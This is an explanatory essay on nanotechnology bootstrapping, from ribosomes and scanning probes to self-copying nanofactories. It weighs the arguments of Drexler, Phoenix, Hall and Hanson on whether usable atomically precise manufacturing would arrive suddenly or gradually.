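# Nanotechnology bootstrapping and the possibility of a sudden transition to usable advanced nanotechnology

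## What advanced nanotechnology is and why it must be built in stages

Advanced nanotechnology is a proposed technology for manufacturing useful products with very small machines. The machines would guide each molecule to a chosen position in a set order, so that a designer could specify the product's structure atom by atom. This central process is called atomically precise manufacturing (APM), or molecular manufacturing in older texts. Nobody has yet built a system that makes everyday objects this way. The word "nanotechnology" usually refers more broadly to almost any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres in size, including carbon nanotubes and special coatings. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and most atoms are between 0.1 and 0.2 nanometres across.

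The proposal comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), he argued that once chemists could design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he worked out the physics of a mature version of the technology.

### From the ribosome to the nanofactory

Living cells already do a limited form of APM. The ribosome is a molecular machine that builds proteins. A strand of messenger RNA passes through it, and the strand's sequence determines the order in which the ribosome links amino acids into a chain. The chain then folds into a protein with a definite arrangement of atoms. The process is programmable in that the same ribosome makes a different protein when given a different strand. Ribosomes are also fast, taking an estimated 5 to 12 minutes to make their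 own weight in protein (cited in Snodin (2022), *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*).

But a ribosome only strings together one family of molecules, and the shape of the product depends on how the chain folds. Proteins are about as rigid as epoxy resin, and many fall apart when heated. Drexler proposed keeping the programmed sequence but replacing the folding with direct placement. In this process, called mechanosynthesis, a tool carries a reactive molecule or a few atoms to the workpiece, presses it against the chosen site so that a bond forms only there, withdraws, and picks up a new load. The favoured products are diamond and similar stiff solids, which the literature calls "diamondoid".

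A fabricator is a single nanoscale device that builds small parts in this way under program control. In the 1980s Drexler called such a device an assembler and compared it to an industrial robot. One fabricator is too slow to make anything a person could hold. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that a device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Making larger objects therefore requires an enormous number of fabricators working at once and a way to join the parts they make.

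The usual answer is convergent assembly, in which machines join small parts into larger ones, and larger machines join those into still larger ones. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe a version in which eight cubes, joined two by two by two, make a cube twice as wide. If the starting block has width L, the product has width 2^N × L after N rounds, so about 30 rounds lead from a nanometre to a metre. The early rounds handle far more pieces but don't hold up the process, because an arm half as long moves half the distance in half the time. Each stage has four times as many assembly stations as the next, and each station works twice as fast, so the stage makes exactly the eight blocks that the next stage needs for each larger one. Freitas and Merkle assume that handling one nanometre-sized block takes a ten-millionth of a second. The final joining step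 then takes 2^30 times as long, or about 100 seconds, and the first metre-sized product is finished after about 200 seconds.

These figures are idealised because they assume a handling time and a perfect supply of blocks. They show that joining parts need not be the bottleneck, but not how fast a real plant would run. Phoenix's design includes the slower step of making the blocks, and its production cycle takes hours. Each of his fabricators makes one block 200 nanometres wide, about its own size. After about eighteen doublings in block width, a factory about a metre across delivers eight blocks, each roughly five centimetres wide. This implies that the factory contains roughly 10^17 fabricators.

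A nanofactory combines very many fabricators with the machinery that joins their parts into products large enough to hold, and the power, cooling and control systems that keep it all running. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page from the Nanofactory Collaboration, the research network that Freitas and Merkle founded, describes one that might sit on a desk and run on electricity and a simple hydrocarbon such as propane or acetylene. It would be made of the same kind of diamondoid parts that it produces, so it could make another nanofactory. Early popular accounts described swarms of free-roaming assemblers copying themselves. According to the Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, Drexler and others dropped that idea within several years of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* because a factory would be simpler and more efficient.

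### What would count as usable

"APM" can mean anything from a ribosome to a desktop factory, and arguments about when it will arrive are confused if the two sides mean different things by it. Snodin distinguishes three levels of APM.

- Core APM is any system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. The ribosome qualifies, so core APM certainly can exist.
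- Complex APM is roughly the engineering of a nanofactory: an intricate system of very stiff parts, working in a vacuum at many operations per second, which feeds progressively larger assembly systems. Nature offers no example.
- Consequential APM is complex APM that also performs well enough to matter. It makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for at most $1,000 per kilogram, and turns out its own weight in product within three days.

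The last two figures give a working test of "usable". They are much less demanding than Drexler's own, which Snodin reports as $1 per kilogram or less and a machine producing its own weight in three hours. Snodin chose the less demanding figures, reasoning that a technology that met them would already be extremely important.

The distinction between complex and consequential APM matters a good deal to how sudden the transition would be, because a laboratory could have a working nanofactory that breaks down every few hours, is very expensive to maintain and makes only a few products. Snodin concedes that the distinction isn't useful to anyone who is sure that consequential APM would soon follow complex APM. The argument over the last stage is largely about whether it would.

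Snodin uses "advanced nanotechnology" as a broader term than APM. It covers any technology that works through nanoscale machinery and has roughly the manufacturing power of consequential APM, even if its machines are softer or rely less on mechanical placement. Snodin guesses that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there would be about an 80% chance that it would not look like complex APM.

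Scientists dispute whether the stronger versions are feasible. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley debated the question with Drexler in print, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short 2015 review, found no consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Snodin's rough guess is a 20 to 70 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle.

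### The bootstrapping problem

A nanofactory could build a nanofactory. No tool that exists today could, and the trouble starts with size.

The scanning probe microscope comes closest to placing atoms at will. It moves a very sharp tip over a surface and can push, remove or deposit single atoms. Snodin notes that such a machine weighs a tenth of a gram or more, while the atoms it handles weigh about 10^-23 grams. To process its own weight it would have to place about 10^22 atoms, which would take about 300 million years even at a million atoms a second, a rate far beyond any present instrument. A mechanism 100 nanometres across weighs far less and can move thousands or millions of times a second. *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a technology roadmap from Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute that drew on workshops at three US national laboratories, estimates that such a mechanism could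 process its own mass in a day or less.

So the tools need to be tiny, stiff and atomically precise, and only a nanofactory, or something close to one, can make such tools. Merkle's *Molecular building blocks and development strategies for molecular nanotechnology* explains that building diamond-like structures also takes highly reactive tools, an extremely clean vacuum or noble gas around them, and very reliable positioning. Merkle expected that making a self-copying diamondoid machine directly with existing technology would be "quite difficult", and concluded that development would probably require several major stages.

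Bootstrapping is the way round this. Each generation of tools only has to be good enough to build the next, somewhat more capable one, until the target system exists. A crude molecular machine makes a stronger material, which is used to build a more accurate machine, and so on. But every stage has to work before the next can be built, however easy the later stages look on paper.

### Two paths

The direct path starts with scanning probes in a vacuum and aims to build stiff diamondoid structures from the outset. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, it requires four capabilities: diamond mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly of the resulting parts, massively parallel assembly, and software to design it all. Roughly, researchers would make a first mechanosynthetic tip by ordinary chemistry, then use it to build better tips and simple parts such as gears and bearings. They would assemble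 the parts into motors and manipulator arms, and then build large arrays of those arms, which would become the first primitive nanofactory. In 2007 the Collaboration finished a computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tooltips which, according to the calculations, could build diamond, graphene and the nine tips themselves.

The soft path starts in water with proteins, DNA and similar molecules, which biology already makes in large quantities. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes nanotechnology, describes the path as a series of generations. First, self-assembling DNA and protein structures serve as frames that hold other components, forming simple molecular machines. These machines make polymers tougher than those biology uses, which are then used to make better machines. The better machines build sheets and then solid blocks instead of chains. Along the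 way, mechanical construction replaces self-assembly, and desktop factories replace microscopic systems.

In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, Drexler described a possible early machine on this path, a kind of 3D printer made of biomolecules that works in liquid. Its head moves in steps of about a nanometre and removes the chemical caps from chosen sites on a surface. Building blocks drifting in the liquid then attach there. The head never picks up a molecule, and it couldn't place a small one accurately because heat makes such a soft machine jiggle too much. Further generations of machines are needed to overcome this limitation.

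As a compromise for the early stages, Merkle proposed using building blocks of dozens or hundreds of atoms instead of single atoms or small fragments. Larger blocks don't have to be positioned as precisely, and chemists can give them linking groups that react more selectively. One candidate is adamantane, a rigid cage of ten carbon atoms that is essentially a small piece of diamond.

A less commonly pursued top-down route, which the Foresight Institute calls the Feynman path after the physicist Richard Feynman, also proceeds in generations. An operator uses a small remote-controlled workshop to build a copy of it at, say, a quarter of the size, then uses that copy to build a smaller one, and so on down to the nanoscale.

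Experts disagree about which path is better. GiveWell found that Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones thought the soft path more promising, while the physicist Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about scanning probes. Jones also doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones. Drexler's end point depends on this step, which is probably the least certain in the soft path. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute treated the paths as complementary and expected them to converge. Their projections, all rough orders of magnitude, list typical product size separately from the quantity a laboratory could make in one run.

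| Stage, with years from 2007 | Typical method | Atoms in one product | Grams per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Scanning probe tip | 10^2 | 10^-21 |
| 2007 | Protein engineering | 10^3 | 1 |
| 5–15 years | Artificial polymer-building machines | 10^8 | 1 |
| 10–25 years | Machines that build solids | 10^9 | 10 |
| 15–30 years | Arrays of such machines | 10^10 | 100 |
| 15–30 years or more | Scaled-up arrays | 10^26 | 1,000 |

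The two rows for 2007 show different starting points. Protein engineers can make a gram of product, but only from a narrow class of soft materials, while a probe tip works on many materials but makes only about a hundred atoms of product. Progress on the soft path therefore depends mainly on widening the range of products, and progress on the direct path depends mainly on increasing the quantity.

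### Three senses of "sudden"

This difference matters because people who argue about a "sudden" arrival often mean different things. They may mean a jump in what manufacturers can make, a jump in how much they can make, or simply that the news surprises outsiders. Any of these can happen without the other two.

A transition to advanced nanotechnology could be sudden in what can be made, how much can be made, or what the public knows, and any one of these can jump without the others. Suppose a laboratory that publishes its results every month can make only flat patterns of atoms, until its chemists find a reaction that lets them build one solid diamond bearing a week. The range of products has jumped, but output is still negligible, and anyone who reads the journals saw the chemists getting closer. A company might instead sell one simple molecular filter in milligrams for years, then announce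 well in advance that its machines will spend the spring building more machines. By summer it sells the same filter by the tonne, so output has jumped without a new product or any surprise. Or a government programme might secretly improve its products and output by a steady tenth every year for several decades, then show the world a working factory. The public would be surprised, although progress inside the programme was gradual.

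Phoenix suggests that a nanofactory might follow "quite soon" after the first fabricator, which is mostly a claim about quantity. The experts whom GiveWell interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities would surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a secret project on the scale of the wartime Manhattan Project did the work. Both could be right, because close observers might see the first fabricator coming for twenty years and then see output grow enormously within one year.

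There are three main positions on how quickly advanced nanotechnology will arrive. The first is that the last stage will be sudden, turning a laboratory device into abundant manufacturing capacity within weeks or months. The second is that it will arrive gradually, through a long series of partial and visible improvements. The third is that the timing depends less on the inherent difficulty of the chemistry than on when AI systems can do most of the research.

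## The case that the last stage arrives suddenly

People who expect a sudden last stage mostly accept that the early stages will be slow. In Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which brought the idea to general readers, development starts with designed proteins, as on the soft path. Drexler expected progress to become "swift and dramatic" only once the resulting tools could build molecular machines as directly as engineers build washing machines.

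In chapter 11 of the book, he says he expects an abrupt change because assemblers could copy themselves quickly and remake existing products in better materials, and because engineers could have new designs ready before the first assembler worked.

Drexler estimated the copying speed from the number of atoms in the machine, in a calculation that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. He allowed about a million atoms for each robot arm and about 100 million for a simple computer. With the tape readers, chemical processors and other parts, the total came to less than 150 million, but he assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. Working at a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. The number of machines could then double 36 times in ten hours, from one to nearly 69 billion.

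A lone fabricator would need more than a billion years to build one gram at that rate, but if every copy helps, the first gram takes less than 13 hours.

Drexler's other two reasons concern what the assemblers would make. People often need time to work out what a new manufacturing method is good for. Assemblers could avoid much of that delay, because manufacturers could use existing drawings to build the same products in a stronger, lighter material. Engineers could also spend the years before the breakthrough on design-ahead, which means designing and simulating products that no existing machine can make. It is uncertain whether such designs would work the first time, but if they did, the first factory would have many products to make as soon as it opened.

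### From one fabricator to a factory

Drexler's estimate covers copying time but not how to get from a microscopic machine to a desktop factory. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder tried to fill that gap at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research and advocacy group they founded in December 2002.

In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix (2005) set out three milestones. Basic molecular manufacturing means digital control over the assembly of precise molecules, which he thought laboratories had almost achieved. Exponential molecular manufacturing begins when such systems can build other usable systems of the same kind. Integrated molecular manufacturing combines their output into large products.

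The exponential milestone matters most for speed, because small tools can make their own mass much sooner than large ones. Phoenix's rule is that the time a tool needs to make its own mass of product is proportional to the fourth power of its width. A tool shrunk to a tenth of its width has a thousandth of the mass and works about ten times as fast, so it makes its own mass about 10,000 times sooner.

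He applied it to a scanning probe microscope about 10 centimetres across, weighing two kilograms and placing ten carbon atoms a second, which would need 10^25 seconds (roughly 3 × 10^17 years) to make its own mass. Shrinking the tool a millionfold, to 100 nanometres, cuts the time by a factor of 10^24, to ten seconds. (Phoenix gives 100 seconds, because of a tenfold slip in his figure for the microscope.)

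The small tool would have to place ten million atoms a second, about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes. But the argument doesn't require a machine that fast. Phoenix thought even 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, would be fast enough for a very worthwhile manufacturing technology. An inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink.

Phoenix concluded that development could proceed incrementally from existing capabilities. In the press release for the paper, Treder (2005), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quoted him as adding that early success "could lead to surprisingly rapid development of the more advanced capabilities". Both statements can be true if knowledge grows gradually but output jumps. For machines that build polymers, Phoenix thought the exponential milestone would be a fairly small step from machines that were already feasible. One modest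 improvement in the chemistry could then be enough to start the compounding.

In his 2003 nanofactory design, Phoenix had already estimated how long the next part would take. The plan starts with one fabricator 200 nanometres wide, and at each step the existing machine builds a version with twice its capacity. Twelve steps produce a sheet of 4,096 fabricators. The sheet builds the first production module, which has thousands of fabricators, its own computer and some spares. A full factory contains 2^44 modules, so building it takes 44 more doublings.

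The early doublings take two production cycles each, but the later ones take at least five because the growing factory also needs walls, computers, spare fabricators and assembly equipment. A finished factory can make about four kilograms per cycle but weighs more than twice that, and guarding against radiation damage adds another cycle. The whole sequence takes 250 to 300 cycles. At three hours per cycle, Phoenix estimated a minimum of about 40 days, "if every design works correctly the first time".

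Phoenix called the three-hour figure plausible but "not defensible", because nobody had a detailed fabricator design. He started with a design by Merkle that would have needed 28 hours to place a billion atoms, then removed a feature that slowed it tenfold. The same plan would take ten months to a year at 28 hours per cycle, and about three days at 15 minutes per cycle, the fastest figure Merkle suggested to him.

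Phoenix was bolder in *All About Bootstrapping* (Rawstern, 2003), an interview with the editor of a nanotechnology news site. He guessed that a crash programme could develop the fabricator in four or five years and the nanofactory in another three months or so. Molecular manufacturing would then become a general-purpose technology "almost overnight", too quickly for governments to wait until afterwards to start working out policy.

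If copying alone takes 40 days, three months leaves about seven weeks to fix whatever goes wrong. That seems very short for the first machine of its kind, even though Phoenix had some grounds for optimism. His factory repeats the same module trillions of times, uses mostly simple shapes cut from one material, and avoids sensors and feedback where possible, all of which would reduce debugging.

He also expected both machines to exist before 2015, but nobody has built either. This counts against his forecast for the fabricator but doesn't test the three-month claim, because the three months begin only once a fabricator works. Lewis (2009), who also expected factories to follow quickly, pointed out that Phoenix's proposal doesn't address how to build the first fabricator.

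### Sixty doublings

The copying argument is easier to check without the details of a particular factory. Suppose the first fabricator weighs 10^-15 grams and the total mass of fabricators doubles at a steady rate. Reaching a mass M then takes log₂(M / 10^-15 grams) doublings. A kilogram is 10^18 times the starting mass, so it takes about 60 doublings, since 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18.

| Doubling time | One gram (50 doublings) | One kilogram (60) | One tonne (70) |
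|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2.1 days | 2.5 days | 2.9 days |
| One day | 7 weeks | 2 months | 10 weeks |
| One week | 11.5 months | 14 months | 16 months |

The starting mass makes little difference compared with the doubling time. Freitas and Merkle describe a self-copying assembler, which Drexler presented to a Stanford class in 1988, that would have weighed about 1.7 × 10^-14 grams. Starting with a machine 17 times heavier would save only about four doublings. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler claims that mature APM could double capital stocks in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, 60 doublings would take about a week.

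Steady doubling could look sudden even to people who had known about the machine from the start. With one doubling a day, the fabricators would weigh about a microgram after a month, at most a barely visible speck, but a gram after seven weeks, a kilogram ten days later and a tonne ten days after that. Phoenix likewise said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* that a complete factory that copied itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month.

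The calculation works only under demanding conditions. The machines must make all their own parts, or at least never have to wait for the parts they can't make. Almost every copy has to work, and the copies must keep making more machines instead of goods to sell. Raw materials, power and cooling have to keep up with the growth. The doubling time also has to stay constant, but in Phoenix's plan it rises from two cycles to five or more as the factory grows.

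The calculation also leaves no time for repairs or redesign. If the machines double every week, a month spent fixing a faulty part slightly lengthens a 14-month process. If they double every hour, the same month is twelve times as long as all the copying. So the faster the machines copy themselves, the more the schedule depends on how often their builders have to stop and fix something. After 60 doublings the builders have a kilogram of fabricators, but they don't have a nanofactory unless they have also built the machinery that joins the parts.

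### A factory that makes its own supplies

Energy would become a problem soon after the first kilogram. Phoenix and Treder, in their chapter on nanotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), estimate that manufacturing would use roughly 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, similar to the energy needed to refine aluminium. Making one kilogram in a day would therefore take about 8 kilowatts, which a large house could supply. A tonne a day would take about 8 megawatts, and a thousand tonnes a day about 8 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. If output doubled every day, it would grow from a kilogram to a thousand tonnes in 20 days, faster than any utility could add the capacity to power it.

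Phoenix and Treder answered that a general-purpose nanofactory could probably also make solar collectors and feedstock plants. Production would then depend on sunlight and common light elements such as carbon, and very little on existing industry. They thought the factories and all their supporting equipment might double in as little as a few days, though they admitted that without detailed designs this was speculation.

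Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, developed the economic side of this argument in 2008. He compared a molecular factory with the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who hoped to use better software tools to build still better ones. Engelbart would still have needed another company's chips and a utility's electricity, however much he improved his software. He couldn't improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper, so each round of gains improved only the part of the work that he did himself.

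A group with a molecular factory could escape much of this dependence. If the factory makes its own parts from raw materials and builds its own solar cells, a faster fabricator speeds up everything the next round of growth requires. The group can then compound its gains without waiting for trading partners. Ordinary manufacturers can't do this. A car company that doubles the speed of its assembly line, for example, still has to wait for steel, tyres and electronics.

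Yudkowsky also imagined sending machines back in time. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 would have a very powerful computer but no chip factories to make another. But if they received a future nanofactory and a library of designs, they could make more nanofactories, and then everything in the library.

A self-supplying factory would also speed up later improvements. Today, a laboratory battery with 50% better performance often never reaches the market because it is too expensive or difficult to manufacture. With nanofactories, the inventors could send out a file and other people could start building the battery at once. Phoenix and Treder likewise expected a prototype to cost no more per copy than a mass-produced item, with no retooling between prototype and production. If they were right, many abrupt changes could follow the first nanofactory, each coming after a new design.

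Yudkowsky didn't think any of this made a sudden arrival certain. He expected factories to become self-sufficient gradually, and he was willing to believe that progress would be smooth, mainly because so much design and engineering would remain even after manufacturing became easy. But he claimed that development becomes less stable as a group takes control of more of its supply chain.

### The premises and what each supports

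The combined argument has six premises. They don't all support the same kind of suddenness.

1. A tool a few hundred nanometres across can process its own mass in hours or days. This makes a jump in quantity possible, since a laboratory-sized instrument would need far longer than the age of the universe.
2. The tool can make working copies of itself, and the copies can do the same. This produces the jump in quantity. Without it, the developers have a very fast machine that makes almost nothing.
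3. Engineers can turn self-copying fabricators into a nanofactory with little new science. This supports a jump in the range of products, from microscopic parts to things that people can use.
4. The nanofactory can make its own energy equipment and feedstock plants. This also concerns quantity, because it lets growth continue beyond what existing industry can supply.
5. Many useful designs already exist by the time the factory works, including ordinary products that it can remake in better materials. This supports a jump in range.
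6. The developers hide their progress, or outsiders fail to see how short the remaining steps are. This supports public surprise and has no effect on the speed of the machines.

Bacteria are the best evidence for fast copying. Drexler's 1988 assembler would have been about the size and mass of a very small bacterium, and many bacteria copy themselves in an hour or less. So physics allows a machine of that size to reproduce quickly. But bacteria are soft, work in water and take in a ready supply of chemicals, and nobody has shown that a stiff machine placing reactive molecules in a vacuum could copy itself as quickly. The step from fabricators to a nanofactory has much weaker support. Cells do grow into large organisms, but the main evidence for a programmable factory made of stiff parts is Phoenix's own design study.

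If the machines copied themselves well but few designs were ready, their owners might soon have tonnes of a simple, very strong material and little else. That would be well short of the abundant general-purpose manufacturing that Drexler and Phoenix had in mind.

Secrecy depends more on the developers than on the technology, and Phoenix gave it more weight over time. In the 2014 conversation with GiveWell, he described two ways APM might develop. In one, a government could work in secret on several component technologies at once and have designs waiting for the finished machines. Phoenix thought this might take as little as ten years from the start and give no warning. He said the programme wouldn't need leading physicists and chemists, so outsiders couldn't count on detecting it by noticing that those scientists had stopped publishing.

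The alternative was a loose public community of hobbyists and academics, who would make progress piece by piece and give society time to adjust. Phoenix had previously considered the government route safer, but by 2014 he had changed his mind, partly because public development made it less likely that one country would gain a dangerous lead. He thought a well-planned public project had a reasonable chance of making atomically precise objects about a micrometre across within five years, using tools that didn't yet multiply exponentially. He didn't expect such a project to produce a nanofactory soon, because that would require too many resources and too much coordination.

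## The case that advanced nanotechnology arrives gradually

Gradualists mostly accept that repeated doubling would quickly produce a very large number of machines. They doubt that the first machine able to copy itself would work well enough to sustain that doubling, and they expect many mediocre machines to come before a good one.

### The first nanofactory as an ENIAC

Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, and J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher at the Foresight Institute, argued the point in a series of blog posts. In *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, Anissimov had used Phoenix's design to estimate how fast nanofactories could spread through a country. He assumed that a ten-kilogram factory could copy itself in 15 hours. At that rate, one factory would become 200 million, enough for most homes in a large country, in fewer than 28 doublings, or about 18 days. He allowed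 another week for delivery. By comparison, he estimated that the internet took about 15 years to reach half of American households.

Anissimov admitted that early factories would probably need a lot of power and feedstock, which would delay this growth, possibly for a long time. Replying to a critic on the blog selenite0, Phoenix put the power draw of his factory at about 200 kilowatts. Running 200 million of them at once would take 40 terawatts, more than ten times the world's present electricity supply, so most couldn't run until more generators were built.

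Hall objected on the Foresight Institute's blog that the first nanofactories would be nothing like Phoenix's design. He pictured a device made of DNA and protein, a diamondoid device in a vacuum, or perhaps a tungsten carbide device that shapes its parts with electric sparks from carbon nanotubes. Skilled scientists would have to guide any of these through thousands of steps to make one more device, and each could build only in its own material. The tungsten carbide version would also need an outside supply of nanotubes. Such machines would be expensive and unreliable, and "very lucky to replicate themselves before they break down".

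Hall compared owning an early nanofactory to owning ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946. Very few people could do anything useful with ENIAC, and computers that anyone could use took decades more to develop. Hall thought that nanofactories would also go through many generations, possibly more slowly, because computers have improved about ten times as fast as industry in general. Even an advanced nanofactory would be of limited use if it appeared today. Its owner would be like someone in 1946 who received a modern supercomputer with no software and had to enter every program in binary on console switches.

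If Hall is right, the first nanofactory won't suddenly widen the range of things that can be made, because it will make only one kind of material. It won't suddenly increase output either, because each machine will usually break before it finishes copying itself, so the number of machines will fall. But the comparison applies only to early models. A later one might copy itself reliably, and output could then grow very quickly. A narrow machine can also be important if it does the right job. Britain's Colossus computers, which came before ENIAC, did little except help break German ciphers, yet they were valuable enough that Britain had ten by the end of the war.

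Anissimov, quoted in Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge?*, answered that engineers would meet these difficulties earlier, while working with single assemblers or small groups of them. A nanofactory would have more moving parts than a typical $100 million factory, far too many for people to manage one by one, so its basic operations would have to be automatic before anyone could build it. He wrote of these basic units that "either they work or they don't", and he thought the microchip was a better comparison than ENIAC. Users don't repair a chip's transistors, and chips spread almost everywhere.

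Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a nanofactory. Hall was willing to use the term for a crude machine that could in theory copy itself, while Anissimov meant a finished desktop product. On Anissimov's definition, nanofactories could spread quickly once they existed, but only because decades of difficult work would have come before anything met that definition. His claim that such a system either works or doesn't is also too strong. Chipmakers commonly start with a process that yields many faulty chips and spend months or years improving it. A new nanofactory could similarly work only in part, or for only an hour at a time.

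### Technical and economic takeoff

Hall's *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI* compares nanotechnology with three older technologies. Each began with something in the world to imitate or improve on, such as birds for aircraft, and then went through theory, experiments, and two separate takeoffs. Technical takeoff comes when somebody builds a machine that performs the essential function, and economic takeoff comes when the technology changes what people can buy and do.

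| Technology | Experiments | Technical takeoff | Economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Newcomen's mine pumps | Watt's engine, machine tools, high-pressure steam | Railways, steamships, factories |
| Flight | Gliders, wind tunnels | The Wright brothers' aeroplane | Airmail, fighter aircraft, passenger services |
| Computers | Data processing, ENIAC | Programs stored in memory as data | Accounting, databases, process control |
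| Nanotechnology | Nanodevices, positional chemistry | Molecular machine tools | Nanofactories, cheap super-materials |

The gap between the two takeoffs has varied. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and the first steam railway between two cities opened in 1830. Aircraft went from the Wrights' first flight in 1903 to fighters and airmail in little more than a decade. Hall calls technical takeoff "a crack in the dam", because it proves that the concept works, gives engineers something to practise on and attracts money. A working molecular machine tool would also give the public some warning of the nanofactory, unless its builders kept it secret.

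People who expect a sudden last stage can answer that copying would close the gap. A molecular machine tool might build others like it, which the Wrights' aeroplane couldn't do. Hall agrees that this matters, and says that for many technologies the key to takeoff is "autogeny", meaning roughly that the technology helps to make itself.

But ordinary machine tools have this property too. Workshops have used lathes to make parts for better lathes for about two centuries, yet industry grew over decades because every new lathe also needed iron, a building and a trained operator. Sudden growth would also require the independence from suppliers that Yudkowsky described, and machines that run without trained operators.

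### From 3D printers to Zeno's Factory

In a follow-up for the Foresight Institute, Hall argued that a nanofactory is, to its user, just a 3D printer that can make more things. Printers would become cheaper and more capable, someone would add nanoscale features such as embedded circuits, and sellers would start calling the result a nanofactory. He saw no reason to expect a sudden jump along this "smooth growth curve".

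Sales of 3D printing fit a smooth curve. According to figures from MIT (2020), the market for machines and services grew by an average of 26% a year for 27 years, reaching $5.2 billion in 2015. At that rate it doubled every three years and grew about 500-fold overall. In 2015 it was still only about 0.03% of world manufacturing, and at the same growth rate it would have needed roughly another 20 years to reach 3%. However, these figures measure sales, which can double without printers getting any closer to placing atoms.

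There is also a physical reason to doubt that printers can improve smoothly all the way down to atoms. Physics Today's *top down nanomanufacturing* describes Tennant's law, an approximate rule that holds for techniques ranging from optical lithography to scanning probes:

T = αL⁵

T is the area that a tool can pattern in a given time, L is the size of the features it makes, and α is a constant that engineers try to raise. With α fixed, shrinking the features from 100 nanometres to one nanometre makes the work ten billion times slower, so a job that took one second would take more than 300 years. Reaching atomic precision at a useful speed therefore requires a very different kind of tool, such as an array of fabricators.

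Phoenix (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, made a similar point against the gradual view. He argued that different technologies can improve at different speeds, and that transistors let computers improve much faster than vacuum tubes ever could have. We therefore couldn't use steady progress in one kind of manufacturing to predict how fast its replacement would improve. But the transition in his example wasn't very sudden. Physicists built the first transistor in 1947, and manufacturers took about a decade to start selling many transistor computers.

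Hall also argued that large plants would stay ahead of small ones, because a billion-dollar factory can always outproduce a million-dollar factory, which can outproduce a countertop machine. He expected industrial plants to make tabletop nanofactories long before such machines could make each other. The tabletop machines would become as common as laser printers and make "almost anything" except programmable mechanosynthetic equipment, which specialised plants would make faster and more cheaply. If so, a household machine could never set off the flood that Anissimov described, and the owners of the large plants would decide how many household machines to build.

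The same post contains a large concession. Hall says that a factory able to copy itself shouldn't simply keep doing so. Its owners should use the first two factories to build a larger system with more specialised production lines, which works faster, and then use that to build a still better one. Each generation is bigger than the last and takes less time to build. Suppose, for example, that each doubles the size of the system, that the first takes eight weeks and that every later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds 16 weeks, however many generations there are. After t weeks the system has grown by a factor of

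1 / (1 − t/16)

which is 2 after eight weeks, 4 after twelve and 16 after fifteen. In the formula, growth becomes infinite in week 16. Hall called the idea "Zeno's Factory", and accepted that resources and the speed of light would stop a real one.

Hall guessed that once engineers had a nanofactory as complex as the one Anissimov described, they would be within a month of replacing all the infrastructure on Earth. This is more extreme than Anissimov's forecast, which only put a nanofactory in most homes. Hall's main condition was that designs for each successive system must be available. So he expected gradual progress in the decades before a mature nanofactory, and in the products people would use in that time, but he thought change could be sudden afterwards. Foresight Institute's *replicating nanofactories redux* said it was quite likely that nanotechnology and AI would have a transformation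 "well underway within the coming half-century".

### Why a self-sufficient factory might come last

In *Dreams of Autarky* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection that would apply even if the machines worked well. He argued that futurists tend to imagine technologies that depend too little on the rest of the economy. His examples of this autarky, or self-sufficiency, include space colonies and what he calls "genie nanotech", a general-purpose factory that needs only designs and a few standard chemicals.

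People became rich by specialising and trading. A modern factory buys parts from specialists elsewhere, who buy their own parts and materials from other specialists. Transport is expensive, but Hanson thinks the gains from specialisation are far larger. A self-contained factory would give up those gains, so it would start out worse than a network of specialised plants using equally advanced tools. Hanson accepts that such a factory is physically possible, but doubts that many people would build one while the alternative was better.

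Hanson also separates precise control of atoms from complete automation. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in it about 5%. Nanotechnology could directly make only that capital cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would require one device to plan production, check quality, deal with waste and recover from errors without human help. Hanson thought this would take AI far more advanced than any in 2001. AI has improved greatly since then, so this part of his case is weaker, though the argument from specialisation doesn't depend on it.

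Hanson (1996), in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, listed what the imagined device would have to do: turn ordinary surrounding matter into feedstock, scan an object down to its atoms, plan how to build it, retool itself to carry out the plan with few errors, and either repair or replace itself before it wore out. Engineers might achieve several of these without having the whole device, but each partial success could be useful, and manufacturers might adopt them one at a time over many years.

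Hanson continued the argument with Yudkowsky in 2008, in essays and replies collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson gave the rule of thumb that the throughput of a plant processing bulk materials rises with its volume, while the cost of its machinery rises with its surface area. A plant with eight times the throughput therefore costs only about four times as much, which halves the capital needed per unit of output. Local plants have other advantages, such as cheaper delivery and more varied products. Hanson argued that these advantages could be larger or smaller than the savings from scale.

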